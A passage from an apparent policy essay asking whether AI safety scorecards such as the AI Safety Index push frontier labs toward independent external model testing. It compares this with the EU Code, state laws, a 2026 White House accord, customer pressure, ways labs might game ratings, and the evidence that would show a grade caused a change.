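More recent changes coincide with new rules, and the main rules that concern outsiders are listed below. The last entry is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of several companies signed on September 29, 2026. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

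| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires concerning outsiders | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter | Assessment by qualified independent evaluators with adequate access, information, time and resources, with some exceptions | EU obligations for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
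| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved, with each new or substantially modified frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The same kind of summary | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The same kind of summary, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance with framework obligations | Audits from January 1, 2028 |
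| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's owner SpaceX | An independent external auditor to assess whether internal controls work | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 |

The EU's Code is the only one of these that calls for independent tests of models. Its examples of adequate access include a model's chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code plausibly explains why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have continued testing, but it doesn't explain the differences between labs very well. Mistral signed the Code and xAI signed the relevant chapter, yet the Index records no outside testing at either. Meta declined to sign but named more outside organizations than any other lab.

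The American state laws explain disclosure better than testing, since their reporting rules don't require labs to use outside testers. But a lab that would have to disclose that it used none might hire some first to protect its reputation. Raters rely on the same concern for reputation, but they use a voluntary survey instead of a legal duty to disclose.

The federal government has much more power over AI labs than scorecards do. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. Hiscott and colleagues compare the limited preview of GPT-5.6, which the government requested, with the government's earlier intervention at Anthropic. The risk of losing a product launch gives a company a far better reason to cooperate with government testers than the risk of losing a third of a grade point.

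Further rules may be coming, and labs might prepare for them early. Hashim and colleagues describe three federal bills that would each create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which they say would in effect formalize the current administration's approach. That bill and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and public use.

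Most of this happened after the July 2026 edition's cutoff, so it can't explain that edition's results, but it will make the next edition's results hard to interpret. For example, in July the Future of Life Institute recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta set up auditing mechanisms for its framework. Both companies may have auditors by January, but the White House accord would be a more obvious cause than the Index. xAI's owner also signed the accord, although xAI had just ignored the Index's survey.

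The accord may change little. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it leaves open the possibility of making its steps law later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The companies aim to have independent board committees meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance. None of these measures requires outside testing of a model before release.

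Scorecards might also influence labs through the law. SaferAI hopes that regulators will use its findings to spot gaps, and the Future of Life Institute's panel concluded in July that frontier AI safety could no longer depend on self-governance. If a low grade persuades legislators to require audits, the law's effects on labs are also effects of the scorecard. Showing this would take evidence from the legislators, such as a hearing in which a bill's sponsor relied on the grades.

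Customers are another possible cause. A bank or hospital might ask for independent test results before it buys access to a model, with or without a public ranking. But some customers may want to handle safety themselves, as Mistral has argued. If Mistral's own customers do, it may lose very few sales by placing last in the Index.

### How ranking could backfire

A lab can rank first without earning a good grade, as Anthropic does in the AI Safety Index with a C+. The leading lab can keep its place by improving only as fast as its closest rival, and headlines may mention the rank but not the grade. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) opens by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts.

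Raters do show how far the top-ranked lab falls short. The Index grades labs against fixed descriptions, so the gap between a C+ and an A remains visible however weak the competition is. SaferAI's peer ceiling implies that Anthropic could raise its SaferAI score by half just by adopting provisions that its competitors already have. Journalists can leave these numbers out, but being ranked first can also attract scrutiny. Krishan used Anthropic's first place to make a reported link to a deadly strike on an Iranian school look worse.

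Labs might also game the testing indicator by choosing lenient testers, or by adding names without giving anyone deeper access. Adding names doesn't seem to have worked so far, since Meta named far more testers than Anthropic and still got a lower grade in Risk Assessment. The survey also covers access, time and financial ties, which makes a padded list easier to spot.

Lenient testers are hard to detect, because a report that finds nothing may mean that the model is safe or that the testers didn't look very hard. The best remedy is for the same testers to run comparable tests at several labs and publish enough detail for others to judge the work. UK AISI and Apollo already work with more than one lab, so this is partly happening.

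The current reviews may also encourage silence, because the institute criticized by name only the labs that had disclosed paying their testers. Raters could fix this by announcing in advance that they will treat a blank as the worst available answer. Some labs might then stop responding altogether, as xAI did, but the survey would lose little from labs that already withhold every unfavorable fact.

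Ambitious promises also expose labs to criticism. Reviewers could accuse Anthropic of retreating because it had made such a promise, a charge that a lab avoids if it never promised to pause. SB 53's fines for violating a framework add a financial risk. Cautious lawyers will therefore prefer phrases like "may consider", which Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use for significant decisions such as pausing.

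The grades show that this danger is limited for now. DeepSeek and Mistral have no published framework and got an F for Safety Frameworks, while Anthropic got the highest grade despite its retreat. A lab still gets a better grade by promising a lot and then backing down than by promising nothing. But if reviewers are more lenient toward broken promises, labs have less reason to keep them. A sensible compromise would be to grade the current framework on its merits and report every weakened commitment separately, with the lab's explanation.

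Finally, labs could use grades as advertising. One of the Index's reviewers complained of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks. A good rank would help with this, particularly among customers who don't know that the top grade is a C+.

Ranking can work only if labs do some advertising of their results, because a lab that can't benefit from a good grade has no reason to want one. A company that advertises its rank also has more to lose if that rank falls. Such advertising is healthy if the grade reflects careful work, but harmful if customers take it as proof that a model is safe. Raters could reduce the harm by asking labs to quote their letter grade whenever they mention their rank.

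### What would count as evidence

xAI has provided a useful example of a change with a clear cause. After unauthorized changes to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that steer the model, led to incidents in February and May 2025, it published its prompts and promised to keep them up to date. The change came soon after the second incident and addressed the specific problem. A lab that changed its testing terms shortly after a bad grade, and said that the grade was a reason, would provide similar evidence for ranking.

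The effect of ranking would be easiest to see in practices that raters ask for but laws don't require. The best one to watch is testers' freedom to publish. It is one of the Index's four dimensions of independence, but neither the state laws' reporting rules nor the EU Code provisions that the institute summarizes require it. So far it has barely changed at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If several labs gave up their control over publication soon after reviewers criticized it, ranking would be a much more likely explanation for that change than it is for labs' hiring auditors.

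Researchers could also compare labs that the Index covers with similar ones that it leaves out. The institute chooses companies partly by their position on a public leaderboard of model capabilities, so labs just above and just below the cutoff should be fairly alike. Mistral joined in July 2026, so its next few releases could help show whether being covered affects testing. The comparison would still be rough, because a lab that is becoming more capable has other reasons to test more.

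A rater could get cleaner evidence by running an experiment. The institute could pick four of its nine labs at random and send them detailed private recommendations on external testing six months before the next edition. If all four improved and none of the other five did, chance alone would produce that result once in 126 draws. But if three of the four improved and one of the other five did too, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. With nine labs, the experiment could detect only a very large effect.

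A better test would be to randomize recommendations within each lab. The rater could list ten comparable improvements, such as longer access or a published contract template, and press each lab on five chosen at random. If labs adopted those five much more often than the rest, new laws or new leadership couldn't easily explain the difference, because they would affect both halves of the list. This would show whether pressure from a rater works, but not whether labs acted because they feared a bad grade or because the advice was good.

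Records inside the labs could help show whether a grade led to a change. Board papers or emails might show executives discussing a grade before they approved a change, and testers' contracts would show when the terms changed. An outside auditor could check both. Without waiting for an audit, testers could report after each project how long they had, which version they used and what they were forbidden to publish. These reports would also show whether a lab with a rising grade had done more for its testers than mention them.
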